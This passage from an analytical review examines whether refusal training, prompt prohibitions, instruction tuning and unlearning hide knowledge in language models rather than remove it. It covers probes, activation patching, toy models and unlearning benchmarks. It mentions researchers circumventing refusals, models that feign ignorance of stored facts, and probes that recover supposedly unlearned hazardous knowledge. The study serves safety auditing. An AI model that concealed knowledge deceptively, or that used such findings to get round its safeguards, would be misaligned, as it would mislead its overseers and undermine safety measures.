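They compared these scores with the original probes' predictions using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the entities. For the larger Gemma, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for both IQ and the percentage of women in occupations, and it was higher on average for countries. As before, each figure comes from the best-performing layer.

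The evidence does not establish the claim in Shrivastava and Holtzman's abstract that the models "actively" use the information. A model that will give a figure for the income inequality of two countries can also say which figure is higher, so the comparisons are the same question in another form. Agreement between the figures and the comparisons shows that the model's answers are consistent, which is useful to know because those answers can vary a lot with the prompt. It doesn't show that the associations influence the model's advice about what to study.

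The models tend to refuse the comparisons, so Shrivastava and Holtzman had to circumvent refusals here too. They could not do this for invented people, and they left that group out. The rankings therefore describe what a model does after its guardrail has failed. But the worry about hidden influence is that the associations affect the reply even when the guardrail works.

A more basic difficulty is that the evidence is a correlation. The probe and the rankings could both follow something broader, such as the prestige of an occupation, and the model might never use the direction that the probe found. One could test this by shifting the activations along that direction and checking whether the rankings change, with a shift of the same size in a random direction as a control. The Texas and California experiment by Lindsey and colleagues was a test of this kind. Shrivastava and Holtzman say that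 intervention was not their aim, and elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that the models "may be" using the representations.

As further support, they report that in the larger Gemma, the attributes their probes decode well also tend to transfer well from the base model and to match the rankings. We would expect this if the model used a single representation throughout, but we would expect it equally if some associations, such as which occupations employ many women, were so strong in ordinary text that they showed up in any test.

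### Concepts that a prompt forbids

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* studies suppression that comes from a prompt instead of refusal training. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may find the thought harder to avoid. The paper examines whether telling a language model not to mention something has a comparable effect inside the model.

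It uses 17 concepts, such as white bears, and eight contexts for each, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each context has five versions. One leaves the concept out, one asks the model to include it, one forbids it by name, one forbids it by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and one forbids something unrelated, such as flowers. A linear probe, trained on sentences with and without the concept, then scores the activations between 0 and 1 for how strongly they indicate it.

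The scores below are for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, at the positions of the words associated with the concept. The effect size is the average difference between the forbidden and absent versions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested | Effect size (forbidden vs absent) |
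|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 2.66 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 0.224 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 1.62 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 | 1.52 |

These effects are very large, and the top row accounts for most of their size. Layer 0 appears to be the vectors that enter the network, before any attention or MLP has acted on them. The effect there is already close to 2, and it is exactly the same whether the prompt forbids a concept or requests it. Detecting "white bear" in the vectors for those words shows only that the prompt contains them. In later layers, the effects for the two versions stay within about 0.07 of each other, so the instruction not to mention the bear makes little difference to this probe's results.

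Reading the activations at the end of the prompt gives a fairer test, because information has to travel there from the forbidden words. The effect is much smaller there, peaking at 0.72 in layer 3 and fading in deeper layers. Even this peak looks suspicious, because at the same layer a prompt that requests the concept scores 0.366, slightly below the 0.389 for a prompt without it. The probe may be responding to how recently the words occurred. In the paper's examples, "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas the request to include it continues with "in the description".

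The versions that forbid a concept by description should be more informative, since they never name it. Averaged over all layers, Llama's score is 0.55 for these versions, compared with 0.14 when the concept is absent and 0.77 when the prompt requests it. The scores follow the same order in Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, and in an older 7-billion-parameter Gemma. But a description of a polar bear contains many words associated with polar bears, and in Mistral the effect is largest at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined those words. A better comparison would be a prompt that contains the same description without forbidding the concept, but none of the five versions does that.

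So the wording of the prompt explains most of this result and could explain all of it. The result still supports the modest but useful point that an instruction not to mention something does not remove it from the activations. A model could hardly follow the instruction otherwise. The A/B experiment by Liu and colleagues is less open to this objection because the prompt did not contain the answer that the model withheld.

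The white bear paper also looks for effects on what the models write. When a prompt forbids a concept by name, Llama's replies are slightly closer in meaning to that concept than when the prompt leaves it out (average similarity of 0.285 versus 0.273). The paper takes this as a sign that forbidden concepts continue to shape the text. However, the similarity is even higher, at 0.297, when the prompt forbids something unrelated.

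The paper excludes replies that name the forbidden concept from its analysis of the forbidden versions, but it seems to keep such replies in the other versions, where 10% to 12% of replies name the concept. This difference would lower the similarity for the forbidden versions, so no firm conclusion is possible in either direction. The exclusion may also explain the reported leak rate of zero. Only 375 of 408 replies remain in the version that forbids the concept by name, and if the other 33 were excluded for naming it, the model broke the rule about 8% of the time.

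The attention results give little support either. On average, Llama attended slightly less to the relevant words when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it, although some attention heads (the units that move information between positions) attended more. The paper does not claim to have found the full psychological effect, in which suppressing a concept would make it *more* active than mentioning it would, and it notes that its evidence is correlational.

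### Same refusals, different training histories

If refusals can hide differences inside models, two models might refuse equally well and still not be equally safe. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *DANGERLENS*. They started from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen1.5 in three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained the other on 1,000 harmful replies before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, less than 0.5% of the time on average.

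To look for refused information in the models' activations, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, the method that turned Claude's activations into lists of words in the earlier counting example. They gave the models 800 harmful requests in eight categories and took the 20 top-ranked words at several points in each reply. A separate language model then judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means to one. It was given the request and the word but not told which copy the word came from. Human annotators checked 110 words that the judge had marked as explicit hazards, and 107 passed.

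At all three model sizes, the copies with earlier harmful training had more such words in their lists. Averaged over the eight categories, the difference was about 0.07 words per list for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest. That is one extra word in every 9 to 15 of the 20-word lists. The difference is small but fairly consistent, since it was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of size and category.

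The size of the difference also depends on which lens is used. In one training run at each model size, Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final step directly to activations from earlier layers. The difference fell by more than half in the two larger models and disappeared in the smallest (−0.006, against 0.111 with the Jacobian lens). When they used a single lens fitted to the original model for both copies, the difference grew to between 0.14 and 0.30. All but one of these differences have the same sign, but an auditor estimating how much hazardous content remained accessible would get very different results depending on the lens.

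The behavioural evidence is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues trained both copies further on harmful examples and measured how quickly they stopped refusing. After 200 examples, the middle-sized model complied with 45% of harmful requests if it had been through harmful training before, and with 33% if it had not. That gap had vanished by 800 examples. At 200 examples, the gap was about 7 points for the smallest model. For the largest it was 4 points, less than the spread between training runs. The two copies had passed the same refusal test, so the test did not detect a real difference between them.

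Neither result isolates the cause. One copy had an extra stage of training, and Yang and colleagues did not include a third copy whose extra stage used harmless examples, so some of the difference may come from additional training of any kind. They also describe a test of whether the categories with larger internal differences show larger behavioural differences, but they report no result for it.

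The words the lens recovers also fall short of an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, "phishing" appeared in 5 of 72 lists while the model was refusing a request, and then in the model's unsafe reply to the same request after 200 harmful examples. The researchers picked their examples by looking for such matches. A model that refuses because it recognises what a request is about might well have the same word in its activations. The judge is meant to separate words that name a means from words that only show the model recognised a danger, but the human check tested only whether the words were relevant and hazardous.

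*DANGERLENS* is therefore better evidence of what refusal tests miss than of what probes can extract. Of the three studies, only Shrivastava and Holtzman's recovered answers that a model had refused to give, but some parts of its evidence are stronger than others, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | Withheld content | Decoder | Score | Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and Holtzman, direct decoding | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Yi (6B) | Numerical attributes of countries, occupations and people | Linear probe | Correlation around 0.7 for most attributes in the 9B model, some above 0.9 | None beyond a correlation of zero | Labels are the model's own answers, and refusal rates vary widely |
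| Shrivastava and Holtzman, transfer | The same models and their base versions | The same attributes | Linear probe fitted to the base model | Close to direct decoding for many attributes, poor for others | Probes fitted to the chat model | No mention of held-out entities |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman, rankings | The same chat models | The same attributes, without invented people | Linear probe compared with pairwise choices | Rank correlation above 0.7 for two occupation attributes in the 9B model | None | Choices also required circumventing refusals, and there was no intervention |
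| *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, concept named | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Concept that the prompt forbids | Linear probe | 0.80 to 0.88, depending on layer | 0.07 to 0.28 with the concept absent | Effect is already present in the words of the prompt |
| *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, concept described | Llama (8B), Mistral (7B), Gemma (7B) | Concept that the prompt forbids | Linear probe | 0.46 to 0.55, averaged over layers | 0.09 to 0.14 with the concept absent | No prompt with the same description and no prohibition |
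| Yang and colleagues | Qwen1.5 (0.5B, 4B and 7B) | Words for harmful goals and means | Jacobian lens with a language model as judge | 0.07 to 0.11 more words per list of 20 | Copy with safety training only | No control for the extra training, and the size depends on the lens |

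## Why can a model withhold an answer without losing it?

Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to base models, and some of those probes still worked on the chat versions. This suggests that refusal training can leave refused information largely in place. A small example shows why this is possible but not inevitable.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the capital of Texas is Austin or Houston. The model holds its answer in one internal number, $s$, which is 1 for Austin and −1 for Houston. It gives "Austin" a score of $3s$, "Houston" a score of $-3s$, and "I can't say" a score of $c$, which starts at 0. With $s = 1$, the softmax gives Austin a probability of about 95% and refusing about 5%. To teach the model to refuse, developers lower the loss $L = -\log p_{\text{refuse}}$, whose slopes are

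$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = 3\,(p_{\text{Austin}} - p_{\text{Houston}}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = p_{\text{refuse}} - 1$$

Raising $c$ to 10 makes refusal 99.9% likely, even if $s$ stays at 1. Setting $s$ to 0 without changing $c$ makes refusal only one of three equally likely replies. A low loss therefore requires a change in $c$, but the model can keep the answer.

Training might still damage the answer along the way. At the start, the slope for $s$ is 2.84, which pushes $s$ toward zero. If $c$ reaches 10 while $s$ is still 1, the slope is only 0.003, and training barely changes $s$ after that. How much of $s$ remains therefore depends on which number moves faster. In this tiny model, training both at the same rate would erase almost all of $s$. In a real network, though, the parameters that produce $s$ are also used for other questions, including ones the model must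 keep answering. The loss allows $s$ either to survive or to be erased, so experiments are needed to find out which happens.

### How much of alignment is superficial?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, and early support for it was indirect. A base model could come close to an extensively tuned one after training on a small set of well-chosen examples, or with a few examples in its prompt. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that this evidence is too informal. Imitating alignment with a few examples doesn't show that ordinary alignment training makes only superficial changes.

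They set out to measure the superficial part. They took the base versions of Llama 2, froze every layer, and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to the final matrix $W_b$, which turns the last hidden state $f_b(x)$ into scores:

$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to bring the model's token probabilities as close as possible to the chat version's. They counted whatever the new final layer could reproduce as superficial.

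| Test | Size | Base | Base with new final layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Answers both true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
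| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On these tests, the new final layer reproduced all of the chat models' gains in safety, but on average only 58% of the gains in maths and 78% of those in truthfulness. In one maths problem, about the cost of some pastries, the base model with the new layer laid out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model got the correct total, \$694.

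For any given text, the model with the new final layer has the same activations as the base model. A real language model can therefore go from giving harmful answers to scoring perfectly on a safety test without any change in its activations. The final layer only computes weighted sums, so if the new model refuses harmful requests but still answers maths problems, the base model's activations must already differ between the two in a way that a weighted sum can detect.

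This doesn't show that Llama 2's developers made such a shallow change, because ordinary chat training adjusts all the layers. The new layer also isn't small, since the final matrix of the 7-billion-parameter model has about 131 million entries. A perfect score on standard harmful questions also doesn't show how well the model's refusals would withstand attempts to get around them.

According to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), Vergara-Browne and colleagues examine how much additional information it takes to access a capability that a model acquired in pretraining. If it takes only a little, the model already had most of the capability.

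*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) follows the representation of valence, roughly how good or bad something is, through training in successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, an open model. The directions that represent valence hardly change after pretraining, but choices that depend on valence emerge only during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the replies that people or other models prefer. Later training seems to have put an existing representation to a new use. Refusal training might work in a similar way, though valence isn't a refused fact.

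### A secret that cancels out

In the Texas example, the refusing model's output probabilities still reveal its answer. With $c = 10$ and $s = 1$, "Austin" is very unlikely but still about 400 times as likely as "Houston", so anyone who could see the probabilities of unlikely replies could identify the answer. A model can also hide a secret completely.

Let the last hidden state be a pair of numbers $(x, s)$. The model uses $x$ to choose a token, and $s$ is a secret that equals 1 or −1. The scores for the three tokens in its vocabulary are

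$$(2x + 3s,\; x + 3s,\; 3s)$$

At $x = 1$, the scores are (5, 4, 3) if $s = 1$ and (−1, −2, −3) if $s = -1$. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases, because $s$ shifts all the scores by the same amount and the softmax depends only on their differences. Someone who sees only the text, or even the exact probabilities, learns nothing about $s$, but a linear probe with a weight of 0 on $x$ and 1 on $s$ recovers $s$ exactly.

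Training on the output at this step cannot remove the secret either. For the usual loss, the slope for each score is the token's probability minus its target probability. Since $s$ enters every score with a weight of 3, the slope for $s$ is three times the sum of these differences. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the slope for $s$ is zero, whatever reply the developers want.

### What a theorem about hidden information proves

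Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to make this idea general. They study unlearning, but their theorem would apply to any training that suppresses an output. It describes one decoding step, in which the model produces a single token:

$$C \longrightarrow R = f(C) \longrightarrow Z$$

$C$ is the context, meaning the prompt and the reply so far. $R$ is the last hidden state, which the network computes from $C$. $Z$ is the token that the system then draws at random from the model's probabilities. $S$ is the sensitive content of the correct response, such as a city's name.

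The theorem uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much learning $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$. It also uses directions in the hidden state to which the output hardly responds. If $W$ is the final matrix, a direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive when

$$\min_{\lambda}\, \max_i \left| (Wv)_i - \lambda \right| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, moving along $v$ changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. The direction of $s$ in the toy model changes them by exactly the same amount, so there $\varepsilon = 0$. Reisizadeh and colleagues then split the position of $R$ along $v$ into $\mu_S$, its average for a given $S$, and a leftover $\zeta$. They assume that $\zeta$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$, and that both $\zeta$ and whatever lies in other directions are independent of the context and of $S$. Theorem 1 gives two bounds:

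$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $N$ is the entropy power, which measures how spread out a continuous quantity is. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that the first bound depends on the layers that compute $R$ and the second on the final matrix, so the second can fall to zero while the first stays arbitrarily high. They conclude that suppressing an output does not erase the knowledge behind it.

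The conclusion is reasonable, but the two bounds aren't directly comparable because only the second is conditional on the context. Suppose users ask for the capital of Texas half the time and the capital of California the other half, and a model always answers correctly. Its output carries one bit of information about which capital is correct. But once we know the question, the answer adds no information, so $I(S;Z \mid C) = 0$. That score is supposed to indicate perfect suppression, even though the model is hiding nothing.

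In this set-up, $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every model, because the context $C$ fixes the hidden state $R$, and only the random draw then affects $Z$. $I(S;R \mid C)$ is also zero, because $R$ cannot vary once $C$ is given. A fair comparison would be between $I(S;R)$ and $I(S;Z)$, without conditioning on the context.

The assumption about noise also fails if the network computes $R$ from the context, because the context and $S$ together then determine the leftover $\zeta$. The leftover can be independent of them only if it never varies, which contradicts the assumption that it has a normal distribution. The first bound doesn't cover the most natural secrets, because entropy power is zero for a quantity that takes only discrete values, such as the name of a city or the toy model's $s$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any hidden information in the toy model, although the hidden state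 contains a full bit.

The toy model proves the basic claim without the theorem. If $s$ is a fair coin toss independent of $x$, then $I(S;R)$ is one bit and $I(S;Z)$ is zero, and both quantities are unconditional. This shows only that complete hiding is possible, and only at one step. Attention lets later token positions read earlier layers at this position, where the secret may not cancel out, so the secret could still influence the rest of the reply.

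Real models also have little capacity for complete hiding, because they usually have tens of thousands of tokens and only thousands of numbers in their hidden state. Unless the final matrix maps some directions to zero, at most one direction can shift every score equally, since two such directions could be combined into one that changed no score. Near-cancellation is less restrictive, and an ordinary refusal doesn't need even that, as the Texas example shows. Finding out how much real models hide, and where, takes experiments such as those that Reisizadeh and colleagues ran on unlearned models.

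### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If refusal is a separate step in a model's processing, we would expect the activations to represent it separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports this for several chat models. At one position in the input, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, and at another by whether the model goes on to refuse. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated. In a task designed to separate harmfulness from refusal, shifting the activations along the direction for each had opposite effects on the replies.

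The study shows that a model's assessment of a request doesn't always match its decision about whether to refuse. It doesn't show that the model has the forbidden answer, since a person can recognise a question about lock-picking as suspicious without knowing how to pick a lock.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, found a direction in the activations that is shared across refusals and affects whether a model refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same is true when a model declines because it lacks the answer. This matters for telling whether a model is suppressing an answer or doesn't know it.

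They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. In each set, one question has no answer, such as a request for an invented person's phone number. Another asks for something the model should withhold, such as a real person's private number. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they took the average difference in activations between the refused questions and their answerable variants. In the layer where the two averages were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models tested. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

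So the two kinds of refusal have a good deal in common. Son and colleagues also report that each average has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because they defined the common direction as the one halfway between the two averages. Even two unrelated directions would each score 0.71 on this measure.

Probes gave a less symmetrical result. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was right 81% to 86% of the time on refusals for lack of knowledge, about as often as on safety refusals. A probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues think safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that the second probe learned to spot invented names, which would explain why it was right at least 95% of the time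 on its own kind of question but did so badly on safety refusals.

The two kinds of refusal diverge most in the last layers, where the difference between them is associated with words such as "presently" on one side and "legal" and "privacy" on the other. In principle, an auditor might be able to tell from the activations why a model refused. But the researchers kept only questions that all six models refused or answered as intended, so these cases were clear-cut. A model that developers have trained to claim ignorance of a fact it has stored is a harder case. Its activations might resemble those of real ignorance, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.

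### Does the right answer survive behind a wrong one?

A model can also give a false answer instead of the true one. If preference training changes only a model's output, the true answer should still be decodable from its activations, but the evidence on this is mixed.

In one task from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the prompt gives the number of items in each of two queues and a rule that turns the comparison into a 0 or a 1. The model has to work out the resulting bit, which the prompt never states. A linear probe recovered this bit perfectly. In one layer, though, the direction that read the truth more accurately influenced the model's behaviour less. A bit worked out from the prompt is also quite different from a fact learned in pretraining.

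*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studies facts in a model called Minerva-7B. It suggests that the model overwrites a correct answer available internally when pressed to accept a false claim, and that when a prompt mentions risk, it refuses two questions that its activations distinguish. This is the paper's interpretation of two separate experiments with different prompts.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, presents evidence that instruction tuning can do more than hide right answers. The researchers put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. If tuning had only hidden the right answers, linear probes on the intermediate layers should have found them, but the researchers report that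 the probes did not.

They also report that in these confident errors, the right answer ranked first among all tokens only 3.8% of the time. That figure is not very informative, because when a model is almost certain of a wrong answer, the right one can hardly rank first unless both begin with the same token. How far down the list the right answer fell is more useful. For common facts, the right answer's first token was among the top five in 46% of confident errors in one model and 56% in another. For obscure facts, its median rank was 42 in the first model and 16 in the second.

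Even 42nd place is high in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but a model could rank the right answer that high by favouring any plausible city or surname. A near miss therefore doesn't always show that the model stored the answer. The safest conclusion is only that the right answer often still ranks high when the fact is common. When the fact is obscure, the model may never have learned it, and tuning then makes a guess sound certain.

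Huang and colleagues' results don't settle whether tuning also destroyed some knowledge. In their main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning. But in a breakdown of the same two sets of questions, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other.

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

Liu and colleagues also used their A/B experiment to examine what it takes to turn a withheld answer into a reply. In that experiment, a linear probe always read the letter that the model withheld. The probe does just as well on ordinary tasks, such as subject–verb agreement, where the model answers freely. A probe can therefore score perfectly whether the model always answers or never does.

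Liu and colleagues used activation patching to compare answering with withholding. They ran the model on two versions of each prompt, one asking for the answer and one telling the model to withhold it, then copied activations from one run into the other to see how the reply changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the activations at a single token position from the answering run into the refusing run raised the rate of correct answers from 0% to 100%, though half of the replies also contained words of refusal. Copying a single position in the other direction lowered the rate from 100% to between 0% and 50%, depending on the layer, but never produced a refusal. Copying three positions produced refusals in up to 84% of cases. Releasing an answer therefore required changing fewer token positions than restoring a refusal, a difference that Liu and colleagues call broken symmetry.

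Liu and colleagues find the same asymmetry in the scores the model assigns to the letters A and B, but here their interpretation is doubtful. The correct letter outscores the wrong one every time in the unaltered answering run and half of the time in the unaltered refusing run. The reverse copy brings the answering run down to 50%, which they count as a failure to restore suppression. But 50% is the refusing run's own level, so on this measure the copy seems to have worked completely in both directions.

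The asymmetry in the written replies is better evidence, although its cause is uncertain. An answer is a single letter, while a refusal is at least a word, which may be harder to produce by changing one position. As a control, Liu and colleagues told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and single-position copies then worked in both directions. Both replies were one letter long, so this control doesn't test the effect of length. In another control, the replies were whole sentences. Copying one position restored the sentence with the wrong letter every time, but the sentence with the correct letter only 17% of the time. Length alone therefore can't explain the result, but the format of the reply clearly matters.

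A successful copy also doesn't prove that the answer came from the refusing run, since the activations copied from the answering run already contain it. In a more convincing test, Liu and colleagues edited the refusing runs using only the average difference between refusing and answering over many questions, which cannot contain the answer to any particular one. At the best settings, correct answers rose from 0% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 and two Gemma 4 models. In Mistral-7B they rose to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

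The same edit, shifting the activations along the average, didn't change the replies of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, even though the average accounted for about 90% of the difference between refusing and answering in the 32-billion-parameter model. Single-position copies didn't change the written replies of these two models either.

Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that probe recoverability overstates behavioural control. Researchers may be able to read the withheld answer, and even locate the main difference between refusing and answering, without being able to reliably make the model do either.

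In these experiments, the models refused because of an instruction in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work similarly, by adding a widely distributed refusal policy while leaving the answers mostly intact, but they have not tested this. They found a similar asymmetry in a small set of more realistic harmful requests, selected because the models' behaviour on them was stable.

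Probes can also miss information that is present in the model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that covered 72 combinations of task and model, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five combinations, adding certain vectors to the activations steered the output even though three decoders had failed to read the answer.

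## Do unlearning and data filtering remove what refusal hides?

Refusal training only has to change a model's outputs, so it can leave the refused knowledge in place. Developers who want the knowledge gone can try to remove it from the finished model (unlearning) or filter the training data so that the model never learns it. Current unlearning methods mostly seem to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Filtering is much more robust, although a filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone puts them in the prompt.

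### How unlearning methods work

Unlearning usually starts from a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set to lower $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the unwanted text. Since $\log p$ can fall without limit, the training has no natural stopping point and can severely damage the model. Gradient difference (GradDiff) limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set.

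Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead makes the pressure fade as the text becomes less likely. It compares $p$ with $p_{\text{ref}}$, the probability before unlearning, and minimises

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\log p$ is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r = 1$ and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope falls to 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less likely. That drop in probability is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

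These methods judge success by output probabilities, so, like refusal training, they can reach a low loss while the answer stays inside the model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations directly. For unwanted text $x_f$ it pushes the activations $h$ at one layer toward a fixed random vector $u$, multiplied by a constant $c$. For text to keep, $x_r$, it holds them close to their original values:

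$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

If the first term reached zero for every unwanted text, those texts would have identical activations at that layer, and later layers could not distinguish them. RMU therefore aims at erasure in a way that NPO does not. But texts can remain distinguishable when the loss is very small but not zero. Suppose two facts have activations of 1 and −1, and the target $cu$ is 20. Moving them to 20.1 and 19.9 cuts the average loss from 401 to 0.01, yet a decoder that checks whether the activation is above 20 still distinguishes them perfectly.

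### What the benchmarks test

Three benchmarks dominate this research. TOFU consists of questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on this data, then try to make it forget some of the authors. MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests separately whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Models learn this material in pretraining, unlike the facts about TOFU's authors.

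Reisizadeh and colleagues used all three to test whether unlearned models still hold information they no longer output. They trained a generative probe at every layer of each model. Each probe started as a copy of the model's final matrix. They then trained it on 80% of the forget set to predict the forbidden answers, token by token, from that layer's activations, and tested it on the other 20%.

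On TOFU, the hidden layers yielded more of the information than the output did for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE, models unlearned with NPO reproduced almost none of the articles, but probes on several layers still recovered a good deal of the text. On WMDP, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO (a simplified NPO) brought the output's score close to zero, but the probes recovered much more.

One MUSE question asks what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on a late layer gave 2005 for all three.

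### Did the probes find it or supply it?

The example also shows why the probe needs a control. John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was world news long before the articles in MUSE appeared, so the model could have learned the year in pretraining. Running the same probe on a model that had never trained on the articles would test this, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control for any of the three benchmarks. They do compare the unlearned models with the original, which shows how well the probe scored before unlearning, but not how well it would score on a model that had never trained on the material to be unlearned.

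The control matters because the probe is as large as the model's final matrix and was trained on most of the forget set, so it could learn what sort of answer the benchmark expects and guess better. On MUSE, the split left only 80 questions for training and 20 for testing.

On TOFU, a probe may also get test questions right by inferring the answers from training answers about the same author. The forget set contains 400 questions, 20 for each of 20 authors, and the paper doesn't say that the split kept each author's questions together. If the split was random, a typical author would have 16 questions in the training set and 4 in the test set. The training answers might mention that an author writes about the sea and grew up in a fishing town, and the probe could then answer "fisherman" when a test question asks what the author's father did. Putting 16 authors in the training set and the other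 4 in the test set would prevent this.

The results probably reflect some retained knowledge, since relearning tests also provide evidence of it. But without a control, the height of the curves is a poor measure of how much knowledge remains.

### Why RMU passed one probe and failed another

RMU at first looked like an exception, but it leaked substantially more than SimNPO or NPO when Reisizadeh and colleagues used their generative probe. It had lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, where guessing gives 25%. The WMDP paper had also reported that linear probes trained to pick the right answer from the four options recovered little from models that had undergone RMU.

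Their explanation is that a multiple-choice test is easy to fail because it depends on the ranking of a few candidate tokens at a single position, and disturbing the activations there is enough to scramble the ranking. A free-text answer draws on activations at many positions, and a judge can give it partial credit.

This is plausible, though it doesn't show that linear probes are too weak. As described, the generative probe is also linear, because it multiplies the activations by a matrix, just as the model's last step does. Its training and the question it has to answer are different. Partial credit can also inflate the score. The judge graded answers from 1 to 4, so a probe trained on answers about biology may earn some points for plausible biology that doesn't contain the fact in question. The missing control would help here too.

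### Training against the probe

If probes can read what unlearning leaves behind, one can make the probe part of the training. That is the idea of PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. It minimises

$$L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,L_{\text{probe}}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $L_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, and $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the total error of probes on several layers, and $|L_p|$ is the number of those layers. The parameters $\phi^*$ are those of the best probes for the current model. Because the probe loss is subtracted, training favors model parameters that make even the best probes do badly.

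The table shows their MUSE results on a scale from 0 to 100. "Retrained" scores were measured after 75 more training steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO that searches for parameters from which retraining can't easily recover the material, and SURE is another unlearning method.

| Method | Word-for-word recall | Same, retrained | Answers to forget questions | Same, retrained | Answers to retain questions |
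|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

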